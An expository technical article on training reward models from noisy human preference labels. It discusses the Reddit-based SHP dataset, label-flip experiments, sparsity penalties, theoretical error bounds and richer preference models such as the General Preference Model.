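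The dataset contains less independent information than its number of pairs suggests. Stanford took up to 50 comments from each post, which allows at most 1,225 pairs, but those pairs come from only 50 Reddit scores. Specifying the order of 50 comments takes about 214 bits, so most of the 1,225 labels would follow from the rest. The timing rule removes many of these pairs but doesn't make the others independent. If one comment overtakes 20 earlier ones by luck, it becomes the preferred response in 20 pairs, and the same luck determines all 20 labels.

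*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a related question, gives a rough idea of the overlap. It took the test pairs from 16 of the subreddits, required more than three likes for both comments, and kept one pair per post, which left 1,497 of 15,503 pairs. At the same proportion, all of SHP would come from about 37,000 posts, or somewhat more, because the likes requirement probably removed some posts entirely.

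The dataset carries more information than one label per post would, but how much more depends on how strongly errors are correlated among labels from the same post. With ten pairs per post and an error correlation of 0.3, the 385,563 labels would be equivalent to about 104,000 independent ones. The break-even number of parameters for a fully fitted model would fall in the same proportion. A few posts supply a large share of the pairs, which lowers the effective number of labels further.

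Repeated comments also make overfitting harder to notice. In SHP, a new pair can consist of two comments that have already appeared in other pairs, so memorisation can make the training loss misleadingly low even during the first pass. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem because Stanford put each post entirely in the training, validation or test set.

### What Stanford found when training on SHP

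Stanford released two preference models called SteamSHP, built from Google's open FLAN-T5 language models. The model with 780 million parameters reaches 72.0% accuracy on the test data, and the one with 3 billion reaches 72.8%. Nearly four times as many parameters raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which would be about 150 of SHP's 18,409 test pairs. Both models were also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, so their results don't come from SHP alone. A single 3-billion-parameter model trained on all of SHP reaches a similar 72–73%, with accuracy on individual subreddits between 65% and 80%.

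These figures would be easier to interpret if we knew the best accuracy that any model could achieve. With ordinary annotation, a second group of people can label the same pairs to help estimate that limit, but nobody can rerun a Reddit thread to get a second set of votes. The small difference between the two SteamSHP models might mean that both are close to the limit, or that the larger one learned more about good answers but also fitted more of the noise in the votes. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

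Stanford recommends training for few epochs to avoid overfitting, because the same comment appears in many pairs. It mentions that OpenAI trains for only one epoch, and suggests that training on less data may also help.

The evidence for that last suggestion comes from the cooking forum. Stanford trained one 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model on the forum's full training data and another on a smaller set, with score ratios of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. The second model was more accurate on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, and Stanford saw no real disadvantage at higher ratios.

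The second model also did better on weak preferences, although it had never trained on any. If the extra pairs had merely been uninformative, removing them should have made little difference. The result suggests that they did harm, as we would expect if a flexible model fitted the noise in them. But Stanford also limited the number of pairs per post, and the benefit may have come from that change, which stops a few busy threads from dominating the training. The test also covers just one subreddit and one model size. It is still some of the most direct evidence of overfitting on SHP, because the training data changed while the model stayed the same.

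### Larger backbones and fewer weights

A developer can also keep the data and restrict the model. A language model computes thousands of features of a response. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that people's preferences depend on only a few of them. Suppose a reward model has d features and is trained on n labels. With no further assumptions, the smallest achievable squared error in its score differences is proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter, it is proportional to k log(d/k)/n. For 2,048 features of which 90 matter, the second expression is about seven times smaller, ignoring constants.

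Nobody knows in advance which features matter, and trying every combination would take far too long. Yao and colleagues instead use an L1 penalty, which adds

β × (the sum of the absolute values of the weights)

to the training loss. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the log loss by more than β per unit. Their theory sets β in proportion to 1/√n, the rate at which the standard error of an estimate shrinks. The penalty therefore resembles the earlier rule that a parameter is worth adding only if its effect is larger than its standard error.

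They tested it on SHP and on rm-static, a set of 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses that human annotators compared. They trained every parameter of each model for one epoch but penalised only the final layer, which outputs the score. The accuracies below are averages over five runs for the two smaller models and three runs for the largest.

| Backbone | SHP, no penalty | SHP, L1 penalty | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, L1 penalty |
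|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.8% | 62.1% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

Without the penalty, accuracy on SHP rises by 5.7 points from the smallest backbone to the largest. Part of this may reflect Llama's better pretraining, but accuracy still rises by 2.1 points from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If larger backbones fitted more noise in these runs, the harm was smaller than the benefit of representing the comments better. Training for a single epoch may have limited the harm.

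The gain of about one point from the penalty is less certain. Yao and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths for each model and reported the one with the highest average accuracy. Choosing the best of 13 noisy averages produces an apparent gain even when the penalty does nothing. If the results for different strengths varied independently, a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs would be enough to explain the whole gain for the 3-billion-parameter model on SHP. On rm-static, the penalised models beat the unpenalised average across a wide range of strengths, which makes a real effect more likely.

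A second experiment avoids this problem because it fixes β by a formula. Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of its final layer, on relatively few labels. The penalty raised accuracy at every training size on both datasets, and by at least 3 points on rm-static. On SHP, the penalised layer used roughly 86 weights (about 4.2%) with 800 labels and 147 (about 7.2%) with 3,200. By Cover's threshold, an unpenalised layer of this size could fit even random labels for up to about 4,000 pairs. Fitting noise should do the most damage in this situation, and the penalty did help more here than in the full training runs.

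The two findings are compatible because a larger backbone can provide better features, while the penalty limits how many of those features are given a weight learned from the labels. A developer could use the largest backbone available and still restrict the final layer.

The evidence linking this gain to label noise is weaker. In full training, the penalty helped about as much on rm-static as on SHP, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to Reddit votes. Yao and colleagues also measured accuracy on test labels rather than how many doubtful training labels each model had fitted. An L1 penalty can help because there are few labels compared with weights, even if most of the labels are correct.

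### Does a more expressive model lose on SHP?

If noise fitting is a serious problem on SHP, a more expressive preference model might perform worse than a simpler one there but better on cleaner data. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this in their experiments, although they mainly wanted to make reward models easier to interpret and to adapt to individual users.

The experiments trained new scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. The simplest version had one linear head. The others had five linear heads, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that weighted each expert's score based on the prompt. The standard mixture puts no constraint on these weights. MiCRo, an earlier method, encourages equal weights. The sparse mixture adds three penalties, which push the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, push it to use all the experts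 overall, and push different experts to give large margins to different pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained each version for three epochs on 36,000 SHP pairs. They also trained 20-expert versions on 36,000 pairs from preference-700K, a general preference dataset. All the models are much more accurate on preference-700K, possibly because its labels are cleaner or because its pairs are easier.

| Scoring head | SHP | preference-700K |
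|---|---|---|
| Single linear head | 70.71% | 83.52% |
| Standard mixture | 72.88% | 84.82% |
| MiCRo | 72.64% | 84.68% |
| Sparse mixture | 70.18% | 83.78% |

The standard mixture beats the single head on both datasets, and by more on SHP, which is the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. The sparse mixture does show the predicted reversal, scoring half a point below the single head on SHP and a quarter of a point above it on preference-700K. But those differences are about 8 of 1,497 test pairs and 13 of 5,000, so they could easily be chance.

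Wang and colleagues attribute the sparse mixture's lower accuracy to poor routing, not to noise or to experts that had learned too little. The drop was concentrated in the academic and professional subreddits, two broad groups in which the router often gave the most weight to an expert that wasn't the best one for the prompt.

These results are also a poor test of expressiveness because MiCRo is almost exactly as expressive as the single head when making predictions on SHP. Its router gave the five experts equal weights, as far as three decimal places of its routing measure can show, and an average of linear heads with fixed weights is itself a linear head. Yet MiCRo scores 1.9 points higher than the single head. Unless this is chance, the advantage must come from training. The five heads may make partly different errors that cancel when averaged, in which case the mixture does better because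 it reduces noise, not because it has extra capacity.

A clean test would compare a simple preference model with a more expressive one on SHP, then repeat the comparison using better labels for the same comments. It would also need to check that the expressive model used its extra flexibility. No published experiment of this kind seems to show the simple model winning on SHP's labels and losing on the better ones, so it remains a conjecture that noise in SHP favours simpler models.

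### Are nearly half of the labels wrong?

The highest published estimate of noise in SHP is 47.77%, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels when a model's predictions suggest they are wrong. Cleanlab flagged 169,809 of 355,456 SHP samples. It flagged 38.97% of the samples in Anthropic's data and 3.58% of those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer.

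The 47.77% figure for SHP can't be a rate of independent label flips. If that share of test labels were reversed at random, even a perfect model would match only 52.2% of them. The larger SteamSHP model matches 72.8%, and the 70-million-parameter model that Yao and colleagues trained matches 60.8%. If flips are independent of the models' predictions, an accuracy of 72.8% means the flip rate is at most 27.2%. The rate would be about 21.5% if the model picked the truly preferred comment 90% of the time.

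Training would also be much harder at the published rate, because the 385,563 labels together would be about as useful as 770 clean ones.

Nearly half of the labels could be wrong while accuracy on SHP stays high if the errors are systematic. For example, if voters reward jokes, a model can learn to predict labels that are wrong about helpfulness. However, such errors would be a regularity in the data rather than label noise, and they would be hard to find with Cleanlab because the predictions of a model that has learned the regularity match the labels.

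The number of flags probably has more to do with how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. Their method labels each response good or bad without comparing it with another. They list 321,600 samples for Anthropic's data, twice the 160,800 pairs in its public training set, which suggests that they split each pair into two responses. If they did the same with SHP, a comment that scored higher than some of the comments it was paired with and lower than others would be labeled good in some samples and bad in others.

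This alone can produce many apparent errors, even when every pairwise label is correct. If a post has many comments and every pair is included, a comment that beats a share u of the others is labelled good in a share u of its samples. Even a classifier given the comment's exact rank must contradict a share u or 1 − u of those labels, whichever is smaller, which averages 25% over all the comments. Real classifiers aren't given the rank and also have to compare answers to different questions, so they will contradict more.

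A value near 50% is roughly what we would expect from a classifier that can barely predict the single-response labels. This means SHP comments are difficult to judge in isolation, which is a good reason to compare them in pairs. Pan and colleagues' training method uses the estimate to decide how much data to leave out, though they did not train reward models on SHP.

### When assistants learn from SHP

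Labels that a preference model can predict may still be poor training data for an assistant. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several preference datasets, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. A language-model judge compared the models' answers to 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data with reference answers.

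Models trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators followed written guidelines, improved steadily with more data. Those trained on SHP levelled off or got worse, and fell below the untrained model in all three families (Olmo, Llama and Qwen). The models and training settings were the same for both datasets, so the difference comes from the data. The experiment didn't vary capacity, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller or simpler model would have done better.

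Banerjee and colleagues had already filtered the data in the usual ways. They kept only pairs with a score ratio above 2, took one pair per post, and used four subreddits with well-structured questions, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. The gap remained in all three families. Stanford's finding that similar filtering raised accuracy may not conflict with this result, because Stanford tested its model on other Reddit comments. Filtering can make Reddit votes easier to predict without making the comments better examples of how an assistant should answer.

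The choice of judge matters for the same reason. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), the source of the four subreddits, uses the smaller SteamSHP model to measure alignment on them. SteamSHP learned from the same kind of votes, so it may reward jokes or signs of lateness, as Reddit's voters seemed to. An assistant's SteamSHP scores could therefore improve while an independent judge rated it worse.

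Banerjee and colleagues suggest three causes for the failure: Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness; the responses are forum comments rather than an assistant's answers; and the trained models' answers varied greatly in length, with a mean of 244 tokens and a median of 81. Because filtering failed, they conclude that the preference signal itself is probably to blame. They may be right, but filtering leaves the style of the comments unchanged, and a model trained to imitate forum comments might lose to the reference answers even if every label were correct. Testing the models after the imitation stage but before DPO would help separate these explanations.

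Reward models trained on SHP have done better on assistants' answers. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on SHP from Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs for evaluating reward models. It chose the better response 70.08% of the time. The same base model scored 75.85% after training on the Skywork preference dataset and 65.96% after training on another collection, RLHFlow. Since SHP's result falls between the two, its labels are unlikely to be almost entirely noise. The result also makes the imitation stage a more likely cause of the SHP-trained assistants' failure.

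The reward model may have learned rather superficial features, though. When Qi and colleagues cut every SHP comment to its first half before training, the model scored 70.56% on RewardBench, about half a point higher than with full comments. With only the first quarter, it still scored 67.12%. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation reduces noise, and removing text also removes details that a model could use to memorise labels, but the half-point gain is too small to show this on SHP. The small drop in accuracy with three-quarters of each comment missing is more informative. The quality of an answer may be clear early on, or the model may rely more on tone and style than on the advice, which has often barely begun by that point in a long comment.

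## Do larger reward models fit more noise?

Nobody knows which labels in SHP are wrong, so researchers can't use it to settle whether larger reward models fit more noise. They can learn more by corrupting a known share of the training labels and testing the trained models on labels they left unchanged. If larger models fit more noise, the corruption should reduce their accuracy more than it reduces that of smaller models. A larger model could lose more accuracy and still score higher than a smaller one if it would have been more accurate without the corruption.

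Most experiments vary either model size or label noise and hold the other fixed, so we have to infer the answer from theory, simulations and a handful of tests on language models.

### What the error bounds predict

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* gives explicit bounds on the regret of reward models built from deep networks. Regret is the difference between the true score of the best response and the true score of the response the model scores highest, averaged over prompts. It is zero when the model always picks the best response, even if its scores are inaccurate.

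The bound splits the model's excess loss into two parts. Approximation error arises because a small network can't represent the true scores, and it shrinks as the network grows. Stochastic error arises because the network fits accidents of a finite sample. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on stochastic error is proportional to

√(D × p / N),

where D is the number of layers, p the number of parameters and N the number of comparisons. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples p, which doubles the bound. Doubling the depth doubles both D and p, with the same result. Four times as many comparisons halve it.

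The best network size balances the two errors, so it depends on the amount of data. In the recommended design, the width stays fixed and the depth grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons justify a network about twice as deep.

The bounds are too loose to show how large these effects are. The paper's simulations use a network with four layers and about 13,000 parameters. When such a network is trained on 16,384 comparisons, the expression above gives 1.8, which is well over twice the loss from answering 0.5 every time.

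The guaranteed rate of learning is also very slow when the network has many inputs. With d inputs, N comparisons and moderately smooth true scores, the bound on the squared error in the scores falls roughly as N^(−1/(d + 2)). Halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons for ten inputs, and more than 10^1,233 times as many for a scoring head that takes 4,096 inputs from a backbone. Real reward models learn much faster, presumably because preferences depend on the backbone's outputs in a far simpler way than the most complicated cases the bound has to cover.

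Clear preferences improve the bound on regret. The theory describes clarity with a number α between 0 and 1, which is higher when fewer prompts have a close rival to the best response. The regret is at most a constant times

(squared error in the scores)^(1 / (3 − 2α)).

With no assumption about clarity, α is 0 and the exponent is one third, so cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by a factor of about 5. The same cut in error reduces the bound by a factor of 10 at α = 0.5, and by nearly 100 as α approaches 1. Clearer preferences help because a small error in the scores changes the model's choice only when two responses are nearly tied. This holds for any method of estimating the scores. A model trained where preferences are clear may fit just as much noise, but the noise changes fewer of its choices.

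*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a similar bound for networks whose inputs are a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. This bound improves when few preferences are close to certain, because it concerns measuring the gap between two responses' scores, which requires comparisons that sometimes go the other way. If A always beats B, we can't tell from the labels whether A's score is 5 points higher or 10. The earlier result seems to favor the opposite because it concerns picking the better response, which is easiest when the gap is wide.

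### A simulation where the largest networks do worse

The paper behind the regret bound also tests the effect of model size. Each simulated prompt has ten numerical inputs and two possible responses, whose true scores follow a sine curve. The networks had 3 to 13 layers and 4 to 4,096 units per layer, which gave them between 64 and about 20 million parameters. Each trained on 16,384 comparisons with labels drawn from a known preference model, and each design ran 50 times. Regret is measured against the known true scores, so label noise can't distort the measurement.

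Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose again at the largest sizes, where double descent might have produced a second fall. A wide range of sizes in between had almost the same low regret, so a developer could have chosen a network several times too large with little increase in regret.

A second simulation corrupted the data but kept the network at four layers of 64 units. It replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the training pairs. As the share of corrupted pairs grew, regret on uncorrupted test data rose and varied more between runs.

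The paper's test of ambiguous preferences is closer to a test of random label flips. If the new probability is unrelated to the old one, the resulting label is a fair coin toss. Replacing 80% of the labels with coin tosses is the same as reversing 40% of them at random, which leaves about as much information as 655 of the original labels, so it isn't surprising that a network with 13,000 parameters struggled. The simulation tried only one network size under corruption, so we can't tell whether a larger or smaller network would have struggled more.

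### Reversing labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) varied both model size and label noise. They trained reward models with backbones of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets, then repeated the training with 30% of the labels reversed. The datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept.

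| Training data | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The percentages don't fall steadily across the first three columns, as they would if noise fitting simply increased with size. The 1-billion-parameter model keeps more than the 350-million one on all four datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model does lose the most of the three on every dataset, and it loses a lot on two of them.

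The last column makes size an even less convincing explanation. The chat version of Llama 2 has as many parameters as the base version, yet it keeps about 14 points more on Anthropic's data and 6 more on SafeRLHF. Meta had already trained the chat version on part of Anthropic's data, which may explain the first difference but not the second. A backbone's earlier training seems to matter at least as much as its size. The three base models also come from different families, so the differences between them aren't due to size alone either.

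Percentages of peak accuracy understate the damage. A model that starts at 70% and keeps 90% of that ends at 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps only 78.9%, it ends at 55% and loses nearly three quarters. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, which seems too generous for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

It matters whether the evaluation labels were clean, and Shen and colleagues don't state explicitly whether they reversed those too. They almost certainly didn't. If 30% of the evaluation labels had been reversed, a model with a true accuracy of *a* would score 0.3 + 0.4*a*, which could be 95% of its original accuracy only if it had started below 55%. The evaluation labels still contain whatever errors the datasets came with. Results were similar on RewardBench, where accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 30% of the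 training labels were reversed.

The models also became less confident as the flip rate rose, with their predicted probabilities on RewardBench moving towards 0.5. A model should respond this way if it learns the pattern in the labels without memorising the exceptions. When 30% of labels are reversed, even a unanimous preference appears in only 70% of them, so a well-fitted model shouldn't predict a probability above 0.7. For one 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise partly corrected the original model's overconfidence.

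### When half the labels are random

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose annotators placed each pair on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model still gives each response one score, but it also learns thresholds that convert the difference between two scores into one of the seven levels.

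In one experiment, researchers replaced some or all of the training labels with levels drawn at random, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels they left unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with a quarter of the training labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. With every training label random, it was 0.532, close to guessing.

Randomising half the labels is much milder than reversing half, which would leave nothing to learn. A random draw from seven levels falls on the opposite side from the original label three times in seven, so randomising half the labels reverses only about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. The labels keep half of their original signal, slightly more than the 40% left when Shen and colleagues reverse 30% of theirs.

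The same caution applies to the paper's most impressive result. Moving every label one step up or down the scale left average accuracy at 0.846. But a one-step move can only turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better". It can't reverse a preference, so most labels still favor the same response.

Random labels reduced accuracy more on harder comparisons. With half the labels random, accuracy fell from 0.728 to 0.636 on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, but only from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety pairs. Results for individual categories are erratic, though. On reasoning, the model scored 0.619 with half the labels random and 0.668 with all of them random, which can only be luck. Afsharrad and colleagues ran each setting with one random seed, so small differences mean little.

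The training curves show that a large model doesn't automatically memorise noise. HelpSteer2 provided fewer than 9,000 training pairs, and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to memorise them. Yet when every label was random, the model's fit to the training labels barely improved over five passes through the data. The learning rate was low, and a higher rate or longer training might well have produced a different result.

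After five passes over the original labels, the model predicted the exact level for 60% of the training pairs but only 30% of the test pairs. Some of that gap must come from fitting details peculiar to the training set. The model was still quite good at the simpler task of picking the better response, so a model can rank responses usefully despite a large gap between training and test results.

### Why noise on hard pairs is different

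Experiments that flip labels at random may make reward models look more robust than they are. A tired annotator might press the wrong button on any pair, but most disagreements and mistakes occur when the responses are close in quality or the difference takes effort to check.

Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every preference keeps 60% of its strength, because the shrinkage factor is 1 − 2 × 0.2. If the errors all fall on the harder half of the pairs instead, 40% of the labels there are wrong, and preferences on those pairs keep only 20% of their strength. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the shrinkage factor, so learning from the hard pairs takes nine times as many labels as with evenly spread errors.

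Over the whole dataset, the concentrated errors destroy less information than random flips spread evenly, leaving 52% of it rather than 36%. However, most of what survives concerns easy pairs, which the model would probably have ranked correctly anyway. If the same features decide easy and hard pairs, the model can learn them from the easy ones, and concentrated errors may do less harm than random flips. But the model can learn little about hard pairs from easy ones if the hard pairs depend on subtler features, such as a small mistake in a proof.

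Errors on hard pairs are also easier to fit. Suppose the model has learned from many similar pairs that one response should score 3 points higher than the other. A reversed label on that pair has a strong effect in training, but the similar pairs counteract it, and the model has to change a lot to fit the label. When the difference is only 0.1, a slight adjustment reverses the ranking, and few other labels counteract it. A flexible model can make many such adjustments.

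An experiment that flips labels at random also can't measure the harm from systematic bias, which more data doesn't remove. For example, if most annotators don't check facts, they may usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

### Tests with errors on close pairs

Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who make more mistakes when responses are close. They used an existing reward model as the standard of quality, known as a gold reward model, and gave the annotator a probability

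σ(β × the difference in gold scores)

of choosing the better response. A higher β means a more careful annotator. Six values of β produced error rates between 5% and 38%. The test was clean in the sense that the gold model itself graded the results. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the gold model scored its choice.

The more than 12,000 runs used responses from models with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the part that learned from the labels was small. It was either a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, and it took embeddings as input. Sun and colleagues compared standard Bradley–Terry training with a simpler classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score.

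With 40,000 labels, Bradley–Terry training did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse above that. The neural network version used the same kind of network for both methods, so the difference comes from the training objective, not capacity. A reward model's sensitivity to noise can therefore change a good deal while its size stays the same.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating hard pairs. For each prompt, they ranked ten responses by gold score and paired either the middle two or the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to pick better responses at all, while those trained on the extremes did well. The average gap in gold score was about as small for randomly chosen pairs as for the middle pairs. This suggests that ordinary preference data contains many comparisons on which a realistic annotator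 is unreliable. But close pairs also provide less training signal even when the labels are correct, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. None of these studies compares random flips with hard-pair errors at the same overall error rate.

### Scaling up with a third of the labels changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests the same kind of noise on full language models. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned the preferences of a gold-standard reward model with 70 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons and a single pass through the data. In the noisy version, each label was drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probability for the two gold scores, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Most of these changes were presumably on close pairs, where that probability is near one half.

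The team let each trained model choose among as many as 8,192 responses to a prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model graded the choices. Noise in the training labels therefore couldn't affect the grading. Without noise, the best achievable improvement rose with the number of comparisons M as

a + b√(log M),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This is slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

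The same curve described the noisy results, though less closely. The share of variation it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the 1.7-billion one. So the trend with more data held at both sizes, and the larger model followed it slightly better under noise. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained only on noiseless labels. These percentages measure only how closely the results follow the curve, so a model could follow it perfectly and still lose much more performance to noise than another.

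The study's theory explains why noise calls for more comparisons. If every response in a set is compared with every other response once, labels without noise reveal the exact ranking. With noise, we can still rank the responses by the share of comparisons they win, but chance affects that share. For 100 responses (4,950 comparisons), each share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. For 775 responses (about 300,000 comparisons), the standard error is less than 2 points. As the set grows, the response with the most wins becomes almost as good as the true best.

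In the experiment, however, each response appeared in only one pair, so no response had several outcomes to average into a share of wins. Any averaging had to happen inside the model, when similar responses influenced the same parameters. The team hypothesizes that this kind of averaging takes more data, and that the fit was looser under noise because there was too little.

### When a larger backbone has less to fit

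The number of parameters can be a poor guide to how much a model fits, because training doesn't use them all equally. Suppose a scoring head reads 4,096 numbers from a frozen backbone, and a penalty discourages large weights. For linear regression, a standard formula gives the effective number of fitted parameters:

the sum of v / (v + c) over all 4,096 directions,

where v is how much the backbone's output varies in a direction and c is the strength of the penalty. A direction with a large v counts as almost one parameter, and a direction with a tiny v counts as almost none.

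With c = 1, two backbones whose outputs have about the same total variance can give very different effective numbers of parameters. If ten directions of the first backbone's output have a variance of 100 and the rest have 0.01, the effective number is about 50. If every direction of the second's output has a variance of 0.25, the effective number is about 820. With 10,000 comparisons and preference probabilities of 0.55, the break-even point for a fully fitted model was about 100 parameters. The head on the first backbone is below that point and the head on the second is far above it, although both have 4,096 weights. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty.

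A larger pretrained backbone could resemble the first case if it already represents whether an answer is correct, polite or on topic. A smaller backbone might have to combine many weak clues to make the same judgement, and each clue also lets it fit noise. The larger backbone loses this advantage if people's preferences depend on something it represents only weakly, because the penalty suppresses that useful direction along with the useless ones.

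Some evidence fits this account. Larger backbones did better on SHP despite its noisy labels. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the training data than the smaller models did, as expected if they had less left to learn. This isn't decisive, because the 7-billion-parameter models might also have been closer to the limit set by errors in the evaluation labels.

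Shen and colleagues also compared training on pairs whose two responses had clearly different embeddings with training on randomly chosen pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with 1 billion parameters or more. Perhaps the larger backbones could already pick out the relevant difference between two similar responses.

Making a reward model larger may help little if it lacks useful features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for simulated robots, then trained a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its movements, to maximise the learned reward. Even after careful tuning, a larger reward network did not reliably lead to a better policy. These networks were tiny by current standards and had no pretraining, so the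 result is mainly of historical interest for language models.

In one of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward network, trained on 52,326 comparisons, ranked 92.8% of the test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on its scores succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% when it trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger network and error-free preferences, but none of these solved the problem. Performance improved greatly when they added one input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network's other inputs already contained the information needed to work this out, but it had not learned to combine them.

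## Do richer forms of preference model capture people better, or fit more noise?

A reward model gives each response one score and applies the same scores to everyone. Real preferences don't always fit this, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they may disagree about what makes an answer good. Some newer preference models can express such patterns. They often keep the same backbone and add only a few outputs, so they can express more without being much larger. But noisy labels can also produce these patterns by chance.

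### Cycles, real and accidental

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a short list of numbers. In the smallest version of their General Preference Model, response A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and response B gets b₁ and b₂. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Larger versions use more numbers per response and add up several terms of the same kind.

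Each response's two numbers can be plotted as a point. Three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.70. Moving the points out to a radius of 2.3 raises the probability to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise probabilities, including one filled in at random.

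Suppose three responses are equally good, and each pair gets one label, decided by a fair coin. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears one time in four. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit to a cycle is 0.5 for every pair, which is the true probability. The General Preference Model can fit all three labels with near certainty, but it then does far worse than guessing on fresh labels, as would any model that fit random labels this closely.

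In the other six outcomes, the labels agree with some ranking, and a single score can fit them with just as much false confidence. Using a single score therefore gives rather weak protection against fitting noise when there are only three responses. It helps more when people compare every pair in a larger set, because random labels are then less likely to agree with any ranking. Labels chosen by coin flip do so 38% of the time for four responses, 12% for five, and about one time in ten million for ten. In most datasets, though, each response appears in only one pair, so a model that allows cycles has little extra noise to fit and no cycles to learn.

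An observed cycle is also poor evidence for a real one. If people's preferences among three responses form a cycle, with each response preferred to the next 70% of the time, one label per pair shows a cycle only 37% of the time. If one in twenty sets of three responses has such preferences and the rest are ties, only about 7% of observed cycles come from real ones.

Taking a majority vote doesn't fix this when the options are exactly tied, because the majorities still form a cycle one time in four. More votes help only if we look at the size of the majorities, since those that arise by chance shrink as a share of the votes as more come in. By a rough calculation, it takes about a dozen labels per pair to distinguish a cycle of two-to-one preferences from three ties by two standard errors. If each preference in the cycle is only 0.55, it takes about 130 labels per pair.

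### What the General Preference Model gains

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork preference collection and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy.

| Numbers per response | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley–Terry) | 74.85% | 90.56% |
| 2 | 80.33% | 91.37% |
| 4 | 80.43% | 91.60% |
| 6 | 82.29% | 91.86% |
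| 8 | 81.00% | 91.90% |

The gain for the smaller backbone is large, and the baseline seems fair because Qi and colleagues got a similar 75.85% from the same backbone and data collection. In this case, the benefits of the richer model outweighed the harm from any noise it fitted.

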